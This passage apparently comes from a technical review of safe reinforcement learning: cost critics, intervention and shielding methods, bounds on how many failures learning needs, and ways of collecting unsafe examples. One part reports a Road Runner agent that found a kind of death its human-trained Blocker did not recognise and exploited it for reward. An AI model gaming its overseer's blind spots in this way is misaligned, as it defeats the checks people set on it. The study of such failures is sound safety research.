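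When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy takes over in the real environment, but the learning algorithm's data records the run as ending there with a penalty of −1. Recovery RL instead trains the task policy on data that includes what followed the intervention. SAILR's policy learns to avoid triggering interventions, and the aim is to remove the mechanism after training. For this to work, every state with a blocked action must also have an unblocked one. The advantage rule ensures this because the action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup.

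The safety guarantee is a bound on $\bar{V}$, the discounted probability that the agent enters an unsafe state while the intervention mechanism is in place:

$$\bar{V} \le \bar{Q}(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term on the right is the estimated risk of following the backup from the start. The slack $\sigma$ allows for errors in the critic, whose estimate may be at most $\sigma$ below the value from one step of the cost recursion, for every safe state and every action. The bound holds for any task policy, even a random one, so it can cover training from the first run. After training, the learned policy on its own meets the same bound plus a term for how far it is from optimal in the penalised environment.

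The guarantee assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe and that the agent cannot leave the unsafe set once it enters. It also requires a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, but the policy need not be safe from every state. The assumption about the critic is the most demanding, because dividing by $1-\gamma$ magnifies every error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplies the slack by 100, so with $\sigma = 0$, an $\eta$ of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound.

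Wagener and colleagues show that $\sigma$ is at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$ if the learned estimate stays within $\delta$ of one that meets the condition exactly. An error of half a percentage point can therefore add nearly 1 to the bound, and a bound of 1 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The error limit must also hold in *every* safe state, including dangerous ones the agent has hardly visited. Nobody could realistically check this for a neural network that learns from a small number of failures.

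In the SAILR simulations, a point robot had to stay inside a region while circling at speed, and a two-legged runner had to keep one of its links within a height range. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained methods it was compared with, one of which filtered actions with a conservative critic like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. But only one variant, for the point robot, used a learned network to estimate risk. The others used a model of the dynamics or a simple rule about height, and all the main experiments used a graded safety signal. The results are therefore good evidence for comparing actions with a backup, but only weak evidence about critics that must learn from failures.

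The simple height rule prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the interventions stopped. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably blocked every action in some states, so the policy could not learn a safe alternative.

### A price on each intervention

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, replace the fixed threshold with a price. A safety agent can override the task agent at any step, but it pays a fixed amount $c$ each time. It tries to maximise

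$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-L_t - c\, I_t\big)\Big],$$

where $L_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$, and $I_t$ is 1 if the safety agent intervenes and 0 otherwise. If a violation costs 1 and $c$ is 0.2, a single override is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected discounted cost by more than 0.2. As in SAILR, what counts is the difference that an intervention makes, so the task agent keeps control in states where an override wouldn't help.

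Mguni and colleagues train the decision whether to intervene as a separate policy, alongside the task policy and the policy that picks the safe actions. In theory, the safety agent could instead decide by comparing its value with and without an intervention, but they found that learning these values and the intervention rule at the same time was unstable. The safe actions are deterministic, so there is no random exploration while the safety agent is in control.

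In a simulated moon landing, where drifting too far sideways counted as a violation, DESTA had the lowest cost per step throughout training among the methods compared. It also improved the safety of an existing policy that had been trained on reward alone. These are small test problems, and the landing results come from five seeds. The safety agent starts with no knowledge of which states are unsafe, so it has to learn when to intervene from the costs the system incurs.

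### Correcting the action

Handing over control can interrupt a stride that needed only a small change. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, correct the proposed action instead. Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will avoid failure for the next $H$ steps. Each state in a recorded run is labelled 1 if the run continued safely for $H$ more steps and 0 if it didn't. A fall therefore labels all of the preceding $H$ steps at once, instead of spreading back one step at a time through the recursion. The method still depends heavily on falls. Four-fifths of each training batch come from a separate buffer of unsafe examples, so that the critic doesn't forget them as falls become rare.

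The trigger depends on how fast safety is declining. Let $h_t$ be the critic's safety value, where higher is safer, and let 0.5 be the required margin. With the paper's settings, the controller accepts an action only if

$$h_{t+1} \ge h_t - 0.5\,(h_t - 0.5).$$

An action may therefore lower the value by at most half its distance to the margin. If the value is 0.9, the next must be at least 0.7, so a sudden drop can trigger a correction while the robot is still fairly safe.

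To find the correction, the controller approximates the next safety value as a linear function of the action $u$. This turns the requirement into $g^\top u \ge b$, where $g$ is the gradient of the safety value with respect to the action. If the proposed action $u_0$ falls short, the closest action that satisfies the requirement is

$$u^* = u_0 + \frac{b - g^\top u_0}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

The formula moves the action in the direction that raises the safety value fastest, and only as far as necessary. If $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the shortfall is 0.3, the two motor commands change by 0.18 and 0.24. The full version also shrinks the correction when the five critics in an ensemble disagree. This seems odd, since disagreement often indicates unfamiliar and possibly dangerous states, but the heavy penalty on relaxing the requirement should keep the effect small unless the gradient is almost flat.

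This shield is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it when the policy is trained. An extra loss term penalises the squared distance between the policy's output and the corrected action. Relabelling in Recovery RL addresses the same mismatch between proposed and executed actions, but this loss pulls the policy directly towards the corrected action.

In simulation, the robot completed more runs under motor noise and sudden pushes than robots with a standard policy or a shield that looked only one step ahead. On flat ground, the critic's warnings came an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a failure, compared with 12 steps for a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. Ju and colleagues recommend a horizon of 25 steps because longer ones made the shield too cautious, although their list of settings gives 5. These tests all measure robustness to disturbances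 after training. The critic needed falls to learn from, and these took place in a simulator, where they did no damage.

### Blocking actions and penalising policies

In all of these systems, the critic or the intervention rule can stop an action before it happens. A critic can instead influence behaviour only through training, for example if its estimate replaces the cost $c$ in the penalised objective $r - \lambda c$. Over many updates, the policy becomes less likely to choose risky actions. But if the policy still chooses one, the agent executes it, however high the critic's estimate is.

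The Recovery RL experiments offer a fairly clean comparison, because four of the five rival methods used the same pre-trained critic. Three of them used it only to penalise the policy. The fourth, an implementation of Srinivasan and colleagues' method, also redrew actions above the threshold. Recovery RL outperformed all four, so the advantage of blocking over penalising can't fully explain the result. Recovery RL must also have benefited from its separate recovery policy, from letting the task policy pursue reward without a penalty, or from both. In the block-lifting task, the penalty methods were quite sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$, while Recovery RL kept violations relatively low over a range of thresholds.

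Anderson and colleagues give three examples of neural cost models that "intervene in unsafe behavior", but do not distinguish between filtering actions and acting only through training. The critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues filters actions, while that of Yu and colleagues acts only through training. WCSAC, by Yang and colleagues, appears to belong with Yu's method, because its limit on the worst outcomes constrains the policy as a whole and does not test individual actions.

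A critic needs data from unsafe trajectories whether it blocks actions or penalises a policy, because it learns from the same cost signal in both cases. A blocking critic can prevent violations as soon as it has learned to recognise a danger, but an agent trained with a penalising critic may keep failing until its policy has also learned to avoid that danger. A high violation count from a penalising method is therefore poor evidence that its critic needed that many failures to learn.

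## Why a critic needs examples of failure

Suppose the walking robot has crossed its room a thousand times without falling, and a cost critic trains on the recorded transitions. With a 0/1 cost signal, every recorded cost is zero. A critic that outputs zero for every state and action fits these data perfectly, because each training target is $0 + \gamma \times 0 = 0$. But it predicts the same cost for a leap down a flight of stairs as for a careful step.

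Training leads to this solution. If each round fits the targets exactly, and the data cover every state and action the targets refer to, the largest estimate shrinks to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value in each round. If it starts at 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.7, it is below 0.015 after ten rounds. A million safe crossings would produce the same critic as a thousand. For actions outside the data, the output depends on how the network generalises, but a network trained towards zero on all its data will probably output something close to zero there too.

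A critic like this is useless to a controller because no action's estimated cost ever exceeds the threshold, and a recovery policy that tries to lower the estimate has no gradient to follow. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that, even with their own method, the agent has to fail a few times if the environment returns only a binary failure signal and all training is online.

The undiscounted critic of Castellano and colleagues (2024) has the opposite weakness, because it can end up labelling everything unsafe. After initial training on known safe examples, the agent chooses randomly among the actions that the network labels safe, and its failures supply the missing unsafe examples. A single failure state is enough to rule out the all-zero solution, because the recursion forces the value there to be 1. Castellano and colleagues prove that every exact solution, apart from the one that labels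 everything unsafe, identifies a region where the agent can stay safe forever. However, the proof concerns solutions that satisfy the recursion at every state, and training can check only the recorded states.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If the robot falls in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, the chance that 1,000 episodes contain no fall is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so more than a third of the time, training on that many episodes produces a critic that predicts zero cost everywhere. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 episodes.

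Measuring the risk takes far longer than seeing one fall. The number of falls in a set of independent episodes fluctuates by roughly its own square root, so an estimate based on $k$ falls has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 falls, or 100,000 episodes. At ten seconds per crossing, that is more than eleven days of continuous walking. If the robot improves to one fall in 10,000 episodes, the same precision takes a million episodes. With three falls, the relative error is 58%, and a 95% confidence interval for the expected number of falls runs from 0.6 to 8.8.

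The critic needs less data than these figures suggest, because a controller only has to determine whether an action's risk is above or below the threshold. Risk also tends to concentrate in a few states. Suppose every fall begins with the torso tipping forward, and the robot falls 30% of the times that it tips. A few dozen tips would be enough to distinguish 30% from a threshold of 10%. But the robot tips only about once in 300 episodes, so 30 tips still take around 9,000 episodes and include about nine falls.

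Even when the buffer contains falls, they may have little effect on training. In a buffer of 100,000 transitions with three falls, a critic that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.00003. Fewer than 1 in 100 random batches of 256 transitions contain a fall. The separate store of unsafe examples that Ju and colleagues use means the network trains on each fall more often, but it provides no data on falls that haven't happened.

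### One fall says little about another

A robot that has only fallen forwards from walking too fast has learned little about slipping sideways on wet tiles. How much carries over from one kind of fall to the other depends on the network and is hard to predict.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers the extreme case where nothing learned about one hazard carries over to another. It considers a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. Its simplest rule is to keep pulling machines at random and discard a machine the first time it does damage. This rule eventually finds every unsafe machine, never discards a safe one, and causes exactly one accident per unsafe machine. The number of accidents therefore depends on how many unsafe machines there are. The rarity of damage affects only how long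 each one takes to find, so a machine that does damage in 1% of pulls is discarded after 100 pulls on average.

This works because the designer tolerates no risk, so one accident is enough to rule a machine out. If the designer accepts machines that do damage in up to 10% of pulls, one accident does not show that a machine is unsafe. For this case the same paper uses a sequential test, which keeps pulling a machine until there is enough evidence of damage to discard it. Suppose the test should separate machines that do damage in more than 10% of pulls from those that do damage in less than 5%, and should wrongly discard at most 5% of the safer group. The bound in the paper then allows about 146 pulls for each unsafe machine, during which a machine just above the 10% limit would cause about 15 accidents.

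A cost critic with a threshold of 0.1 is closer to the second problem. It has to distinguish somewhat risky actions from ones that are too risky, and one fall isn't enough to tell them apart unless an action's outcome is nearly deterministic.

### Interventions remove the evidence

The critic's errors also differ in how easily experience can correct them. If the critic allows a dangerous step, the robot takes it and sooner or later falls, and the new data raise the critic's cost estimate. But if the critic blocks a safe step, the robot never takes it, so no data contradict the estimate and the error can persist indefinitely.

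A further problem is that falls disappear from the new data as the interventions improve. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic only on recent behaviour, which suits it to the current policy, but after a long safe stretch the training buffer would contain no failures. All the targets would then drift towards zero, and the critic would begin to approve steps it had learned to block.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle in agents without a cost critic. Even on toy problems, the agents periodically returned to catastrophic states because they had forgotten them under a new policy. The paper's remedy is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is imminent and lowers the agent's value estimates accordingly. This network is a kind of short-range cost critic, so it also needs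 to keep its examples of catastrophe.

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about methods that penalise cost. A 0/1 signal penalises the agent only after it has entered danger, so an agent that stayed safe would receive no more penalties and would forget the danger. Setting the cost limit to zero doesn't solve this. The multiplier $\lambda$ can then never decrease, because expected cost can't fall below zero, but even a very large $\lambda$ has no effect when the estimated cost is zero. In the paper's Safety Gym runs with a limit of zero, none of the standard constrained methods converged to a policy without violations.

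*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports the same failure and traces it to the cost function. The researchers used an automated search to find a second cost to add to the original. With it, the same learning algorithms converged to policies with no violations in all the Safety Gym environments tested, and performance stayed comparable. This is good evidence that the cost function is part of the problem, but the result covers only converged policies, not how many violations the agents committed during training.

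Keeping the old falls in the buffer prevents the forgetting. A fall recorded under an early, clumsy policy still accurately shows what the robot's body does when it leans that far at that speed. The old transition remains valid because the recursion uses only this one recorded step and gets the next action from the current policy. But the old buffer has no examples of the new ways of falling that a faster policy produces.

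### What the argument leaves open

All of this shows that a critic needs some information about failure, but not that the information has to come from the agent's own accidents.

A critic needs to learn which states are failures and which actions lead to them. A designer can often specify the failure states without any accident, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to any state where the robot's torso is on the floor. Safe runs supply much of the information about actions, since they show how the robot's body responds to its motors. But they don't contain a transition from an upright state to one that carries the cost, and without such a transition the recursion has no cost to pass back to earlier steps. The recursion works the same way whether the transition comes from this robot, a simulator or somebody else's records.

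Knowledge of safe behaviour can also take the place of examples of failure. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) considers an agent that knows neither the rewards nor the costs of its environment and must keep its expected cost per episode within a limit. If the agent starts with one policy that is strictly within the limit, and knows that policy's expected cost, then with high probability it can learn without ever exceeding the limit. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the guarantee weakens to a bounded total violation. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a policy that never exceeds it may still have accidents.

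### Signals that rise before a failure

The graded safety signals described earlier change the argument most, because safe runs can then show where the danger begins. Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a shelf and must stay at least 0.5 metres away from it. It starts braking when it is 3 metres away and slows down by 1 metre per second every second. In three practice runs it does this from different speeds:

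| Speed when braking starts | Final distance to the shelf | 0/1 cost | Graded signal (0.5 minus distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.875 m | 0 | −1.375 |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m | 0 | −0.5 |

A critic can learn from the 0/1 costs only that all three speeds are safe, but the graded signal shows a trend. A critic that estimates the worst value along the way, as in the method of Yu and colleagues, trains on the numbers in the last column, which rise ever faster with speed. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero at about 2.29 metres per second, while the true limit is 2.24. The three safe runs therefore locate the boundary to within 0.05 metres per second.

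However, the small error is on the dangerous side, because at 2.26 metres per second the line predicts a safe stop when the robot would come too close. Extrapolation also depends on the danger increasing smoothly. If the floor near the shelf is icy, the distances from the earlier runs would not show it. And a graded signal covers only the hazards someone has thought to measure. A sensor that measures the distance to the shelf would not detect a cable on the floor.

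Ma and colleagues build the approach to danger into the signal itself. They start from $d_{\min} - d$, the required distance minus the actual one, and add a term for speed, because a force on the robot changes its speed first and its position only later. Their safety index is

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d,$$

where $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are positive constants that the designer tunes. The rule is that an action must not push the index above zero, and that an index already well above zero must fall by at least a fixed amount $\eta$ at each step:

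$$\phi(s') \le \max\{\phi(s) - \eta,\; 0\}.$$

A network learns the margin by which each action satisfies or breaks this rule. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $n = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and a required distance of 0.5 metres, the index is $0.6 - d + 0.5v$, where $v$ is the speed towards the shelf. A robot that is 1 metre away and approaching at 0.6 metres per second has an index of −0.1. If it brakes to 0.4 metres per second over the next tenth of a second, it ends up 0.95 metres away with an index of −0.15, which the rule allows. If it speeds up to 1.0 instead, it ends up 0.92 metres away with an index of +0.18, which breaks the rule. The robot is still well clear of the shelf in both cases, so the network gets examples of an acceptable and an unacceptable action without the robot violating the required distance.

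The network has an easier task here than an ordinary cost critic, because it learns with a discount factor of zero and so predicts only one step ahead. The long-run foresight comes from the weight $k$ on speed, which the designer sets in advance and can get wrong. Suppose a robot is 1.7 metres from the shelf and approaching at 2 metres per second. Its index is $0.6 - 1.7 + 1 = -0.1$, which counts as safe. But if its brakes can slow it by only 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop and will hit the shelf whatever it does.

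Ma and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every relevant state has an action that satisfies the rule, and they choose the constants with a design procedure from earlier work to make this true. They also assume deterministic dynamics and sensors that measure both distance and relative speed. The converged policies had no violations in Safety Gym or in a test that connected a real vehicle controller to a simulation. Ma and colleagues say the method doesn't need to experience danger *consistently*, which is a weaker claim than not needing to experience it at all.

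A graded signal can even supply information about actions that the agent never takes. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) addresses an agent whose safety filter prevents every violation, which leaves the policy with no bad outcomes to learn from. The method penalises the policy with an "imaginary cost", which is the difference between the safety index that would follow the proposed action and the index that follows the filter's replacement. The filter can then intervene without stopping the policy from learning about unsafe actions, provided that the system can predict where the rejected action would have led.

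### How many accidents are enough

Several theoretical results bound how much experience a learner needs to learn about danger from scratch. Most apply to tabular problems, which have a finite number of states and actions, so a learner can keep a separate entry for each state-action pair.

In their 2021 paper, Castellano and colleagues extend the slot-machine argument to such problems. They hold that unsafe events are unavoidable for a model-free learner, but that it need not suffer them forever. Their algorithm starts by treating every pair of state and action as safe. It then repeatedly picks one of the pairs it still considers safe, tries it, and observes the next state and a 0/1 damage signal. It marks the pair as unsafe if there is damage, or if every action in the next state already carries a mark. The expected number of trials until it has found all unsafe pairs satisfies

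$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\rho$ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The lag $L$ is the longest time that damage from an unsafe action can take to appear. The search takes longer if there are more states and actions to try, if the bad outcomes are rarer, or if they come later.

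The same expression bounds the exposure, which counts how often the learner tries an unsafe pair, whether or not damage follows. That bound is very loose because it assumes that every trial might be unsafe. Accidents are limited more tightly, because the algorithm marks a pair as soon as that pair causes damage and never tries it again, so each pair can cause at most one accident. The learner also doesn't need extra accidents to find the pairs that lead to danger indirectly, because it marks those when it reaches a state with no safe action left.

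This algorithm uses a plain table instead of a neural network, and it still needs unsafe trajectories. The need comes from the 0/1 signal and the lack of prior knowledge. Anderson and colleagues attribute it to the amount of data that neural networks require, but the choice of a network affects only how many unsafe trajectories the critic needs.

Castellano and colleagues also argue that learning what is unsafe is much easier than learning what is best. The known bounds for learning a nearly optimal policy contain a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 100 million. The corresponding factor for finding unsafe pairs is $(L+1)/\rho$, which is 110 if the lag $L$ is 10 steps and the rarest outcome has a probability $\rho$ of 0.1. This advantage depends on treating any risk as unsafe, so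 that one accident is conclusive. It would shrink for a critic that has to estimate probabilities.

Their demonstration is less encouraging. A simulated robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided positions, headings and actions into steps, which gave 28,224 state-action pairs, and trained for two million episodes. An agent that used the resulting knowledge reached its goal in all of 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent reached the goal in only 49 after 20,000 episodes of training. But no physical robot could practise for two million episodes, and it might hit a wall in many of them.

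#### Accuracy only where it matters

Much of that effort goes into mapping dangers that a sensible policy would never approach. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) work out how much of this mapping a controller needs. They assume a fixed policy and a controller that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one.

Suppose a policy proposes an action of 0.6 in a state where only actions up to 0.5 are safe. The controller should replace it with 0.5, the closest safe action. To do so, it must classify actions above 0.5 and up to 0.7 as unsafe, because they are at least as close to 0.6 as 0.5 is. Misclassifying 0.75 as safe would not change the result, because 0.5 is closer to 0.6. Massiani and colleagues call the unsafe actions that can change the result the critical set. They prove that a learned constraint that permits the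 best safe actions leads to the same behaviour as the true constraint if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

The agent can therefore explore by following its policy within the constraint it has learned so far. If the constraint still wrongly permits a critical action, the policy will keep taking it until the learner rules it out. Discovering each such action may require a failure, but none of these failures involve irrelevant dangers.

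The first test used a toy hovering craft with one state variable and one action. The agent started with a cautious constraint and collected 196 samples in 20 short episodes. It failed four times, the last time in episode 15. The final constraint missed 43% of the truly safe states and actions, but this hardly affected behaviour. The agent's actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the full range of actions on average, and by 10% at most. In a second test, the policy chose its actions at random, which made the whole boundary of the safe set relevant, and the agent missed only 9% of the set.

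Four failures is an encouraging number, and it fits the idea that a critic can learn a lot from a few failures near the boundary. However, the learner was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that copes well with little data, and the system had only one state variable, which leaves few ways to fail. The policy was also fixed. Massiani and colleagues point out that the critical set changes with the policy, and they leave open how this affects the number of samples. In reinforcement learning the task policy keeps changing, so dangers that were irrelevant under an earlier policy may matter under a later one.

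#### Bounds on violations during learning

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, bound the harm that a learner does over the whole of training. Each state has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The total violation over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\{c(s_h^k) - \tau,\, 0\}.$$

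A very safe step can't cancel out a dangerous one, though it could under a limit on average cost. The sum measures how far the agent exceeds the threshold, so it equals the number of violations only in special cases.

They note that without prior knowledge of safe actions the total can't be zero. Their algorithm begins, much like the all-zero critic, by assuming that every action is safe. It then records which states can follow each action and rules out actions that may lead to states it believes to be unsafe. With high probability, its total violation is at most of the order of

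$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $T = KH$ is the number of steps. The second term is the price of surprises. The agent can observe an unexpected next state at most $S^2AH$ times, and each surprise can spoil at most one episode of $H$ steps. The first term keeps growing, but more and more slowly: four times as many steps only double it, so the average violation per step tends to zero.

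There is also a proof that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Any learner that always keeps its lost reward below about 4% of the largest possible total must incur a violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in some environment.

The bound improves if the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin. The growing term becomes a constant, $S$ divided by the smallest margin. A 0/1 cost with a threshold of zero has the largest possible margin, and each violation counts as exactly 1. In that case, the bound on the total number of violations doesn't grow with the length of training, apart from logarithmic factors. A graded signal reveals danger earlier, but a clear-cut failure is easier to recognise, particularly if the measurements are noisy.

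HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, ask instead how many samples a learner needs to find a policy that is nearly optimal and within $\epsilon$ of every cost limit. They assume that the costs are known and only the dynamics are unknown, which avoids the problem of the all-zero critic altogether. If the learner can sample any state and action at will, a sufficient number of samples is

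$$\frac{256\,H^3 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\!\Big(12\,SAH\cdot\frac{N+2}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of constraints and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failing to find such a policy. Because $N$ appears only inside the logarithm, extra constraints are cheap. For a grid of nine cells with four actions, episodes of 10 steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 1 constraint to 100 raises the figure by only 28%.

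The figure for those nine cells is about 100 billion samples, which shows how far such guarantees can be from practice. In simulations by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, an algorithm that learned while acting did consistently better with fewer samples than one that sampled everything evenly. They think this is because the first algorithm visits the important states and actions more often, which is consistent with the idea of a critical set. They also warn that their guarantees don't cover individual runs, so a system might still spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states.

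### From tables to neural networks

None of these upper bounds gives a usable number for a cost critic on a real robot. A legged robot with 12 joints has at least 12 angles and 12 speeds. Dividing each into ten intervals gives $10^{24}$ states, so any bound that grows with the number of states is too large to be useful.

A network could need far fewer failures than a table of that size, because it generalises. One fall on wet tiles may raise its estimates for every similar step on every similar floor. But the tabular guarantees rely on two properties that a network lacks. An entry in a table changes only when the learner receives data about that entry, and an entry marked unsafe stays that way. In a network, every update can change every estimate. A single fall may make the robot too cautious on dry floors, and a long series of safe steps on carpet may lower the estimate for wet tiles, so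 the guarantee of at most one accident per pair no longer holds.

Part of this problem can be fixed. In their 2024 paper, Castellano and colleagues retrain the network until it classifies every stored example correctly, then recompute the labels with the new network and repeat until nothing changes. This stops the network from forgetting the stored failures, but it doesn't guarantee correct classification of the states between stored examples, which make up nearly all of a continuous state space.

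The lower bound of Xiong and colleagues also applies to neural networks, since it holds for any learning algorithm that meets its condition on lost reward. But it describes a worst case in which what the agent learns about one state need not help it with another. On real floors it does help, and a network that makes good use of the similarities between states could do much better, though the bound doesn't determine how much.

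## Where the unsafe examples come from

The most direct way to get examples of failure is to cause them on purpose. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this for Recovery RL, before the task policy had taken any steps. Srinivasan and colleagues instead used the falls that occurred while their agent learned an easier task.

### Staged failures

In the navigation tasks, the researchers repeatedly placed the agent at a random position and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block-lifting tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the blocks and added random noise to its movements once it was close, so that it would probably knock one over. A block counted as toppled if it tilted by 15 degrees or more. Neither method requires an agent that is good at the task, and recordings from other tasks in the same surroundings would also work. Ideally, the recordings should show many different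 ways of failing.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Second navigation task | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Lifting a block near a swinging arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

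If every staged run ended at its first violation, as runs did in the later training, these are also the numbers of unsafe trajectories. They are far more than "several", though the critics may have needed fewer failures than they received.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this by shrinking the dataset for the block-lifting task without the swinging arm. The agent still did well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, and got significantly worse only below that. If the smaller dataset had the same proportion of violations as the full one, it contained about 18. That is a small number for training a neural network, but toppling blocks is a narrow hazard and the critic could also learn from further failures during the task.

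The agent did much worse without pre-training. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pre-training reduced performance much less. In this task, then, the critic learned to recognize danger mostly from the staged failures rather than from the agent's later accidents.

The same approach is riskier on a physical robot, especially one as delicate as the surgical robot, because even gentle, supervised collisions staged for training could damage it. The researchers also had to train a separate network to label collisions from the robot's sensor readings and joint positions. Any mistakes that network made would have gone straight into the critic's cost signal.

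In a second test on the same robot, they replaced the obstacles with an invisible forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. Entering the zone breaks a rule but damages nothing, so violations are easy to collect. This method only works when the hazard is a place, so it can't provide examples of a walking robot falling.

Staging also covers only the failures that somebody thinks of. Even a large number of examples may not be enough, since the surgical robot's critic had 649 and still did not detect the danger before any of the violations.

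### A person who blocks the action

An agent can also supply examples of dangerous actions without carrying them out. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded each state and proposed action, and labelled whether the person had blocked the action. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and permanently replaced the person.

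The Blocker copies a person's verdict on the current action and relies on that person for foresight. It doesn't estimate long-run cost itself, so it is not quite a cost critic. Saunders and colleagues made the person's judgement easy by choosing catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert. In Pong, the paddle must not enter a strip at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level.

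Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden strip.

The intervention couldn't be switched off, though, because the agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes after mastering Pong. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the policy and removed the randomness from its choices, which suggests that forgetting was the cause.

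The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second, so the agent benefits from any kind of death that the Blocker doesn't recognise. After 16 million frames, it found one by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

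The researchers then looked through the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes and spent 20 minutes correcting them. With the retrained Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong labels can therefore cause many more deaths, though even the corrected Blocker allowed about one death in every 10,000 frames.

#### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

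$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each of them. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which comes to about 4.4 hours. The Blocker needed only 120 examples because the forbidden strip is so simple.

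Unsafe examples are quick to collect only while the agent often behaves unsafely. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the strip, after about 200,000 frames, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that avoided the strip this reliably from the start would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

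A milder version of this problem occurred in Space Invaders. After the person blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the left edge and for many episodes never went under the other two barriers. Labelling would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right. They also suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on. This would be a form of staging without damage, as long as the person blocked every dangerous action.

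### One label for a whole run

Watching every frame is tedious, and many real tasks are too fast for a person to step in. A person can instead judge recordings afterwards. Reviewing recordings doesn't prevent the violations in them, but it saves labelling time, and nobody has to write a cost function.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) divides each recorded run into segments, which can be as long as the whole run. An evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state but doesn't identify which states are unsafe, so the learner has to work that out.

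The obvious approach is to estimate a probability of safety for each step and multiply these to get the probability for the segment. This breaks down for long segments. At 0.99 per step, the product over 500 steps is below 0.01, and in practice the gradients either vanish or explode. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every state the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate for a state and action approaches

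$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

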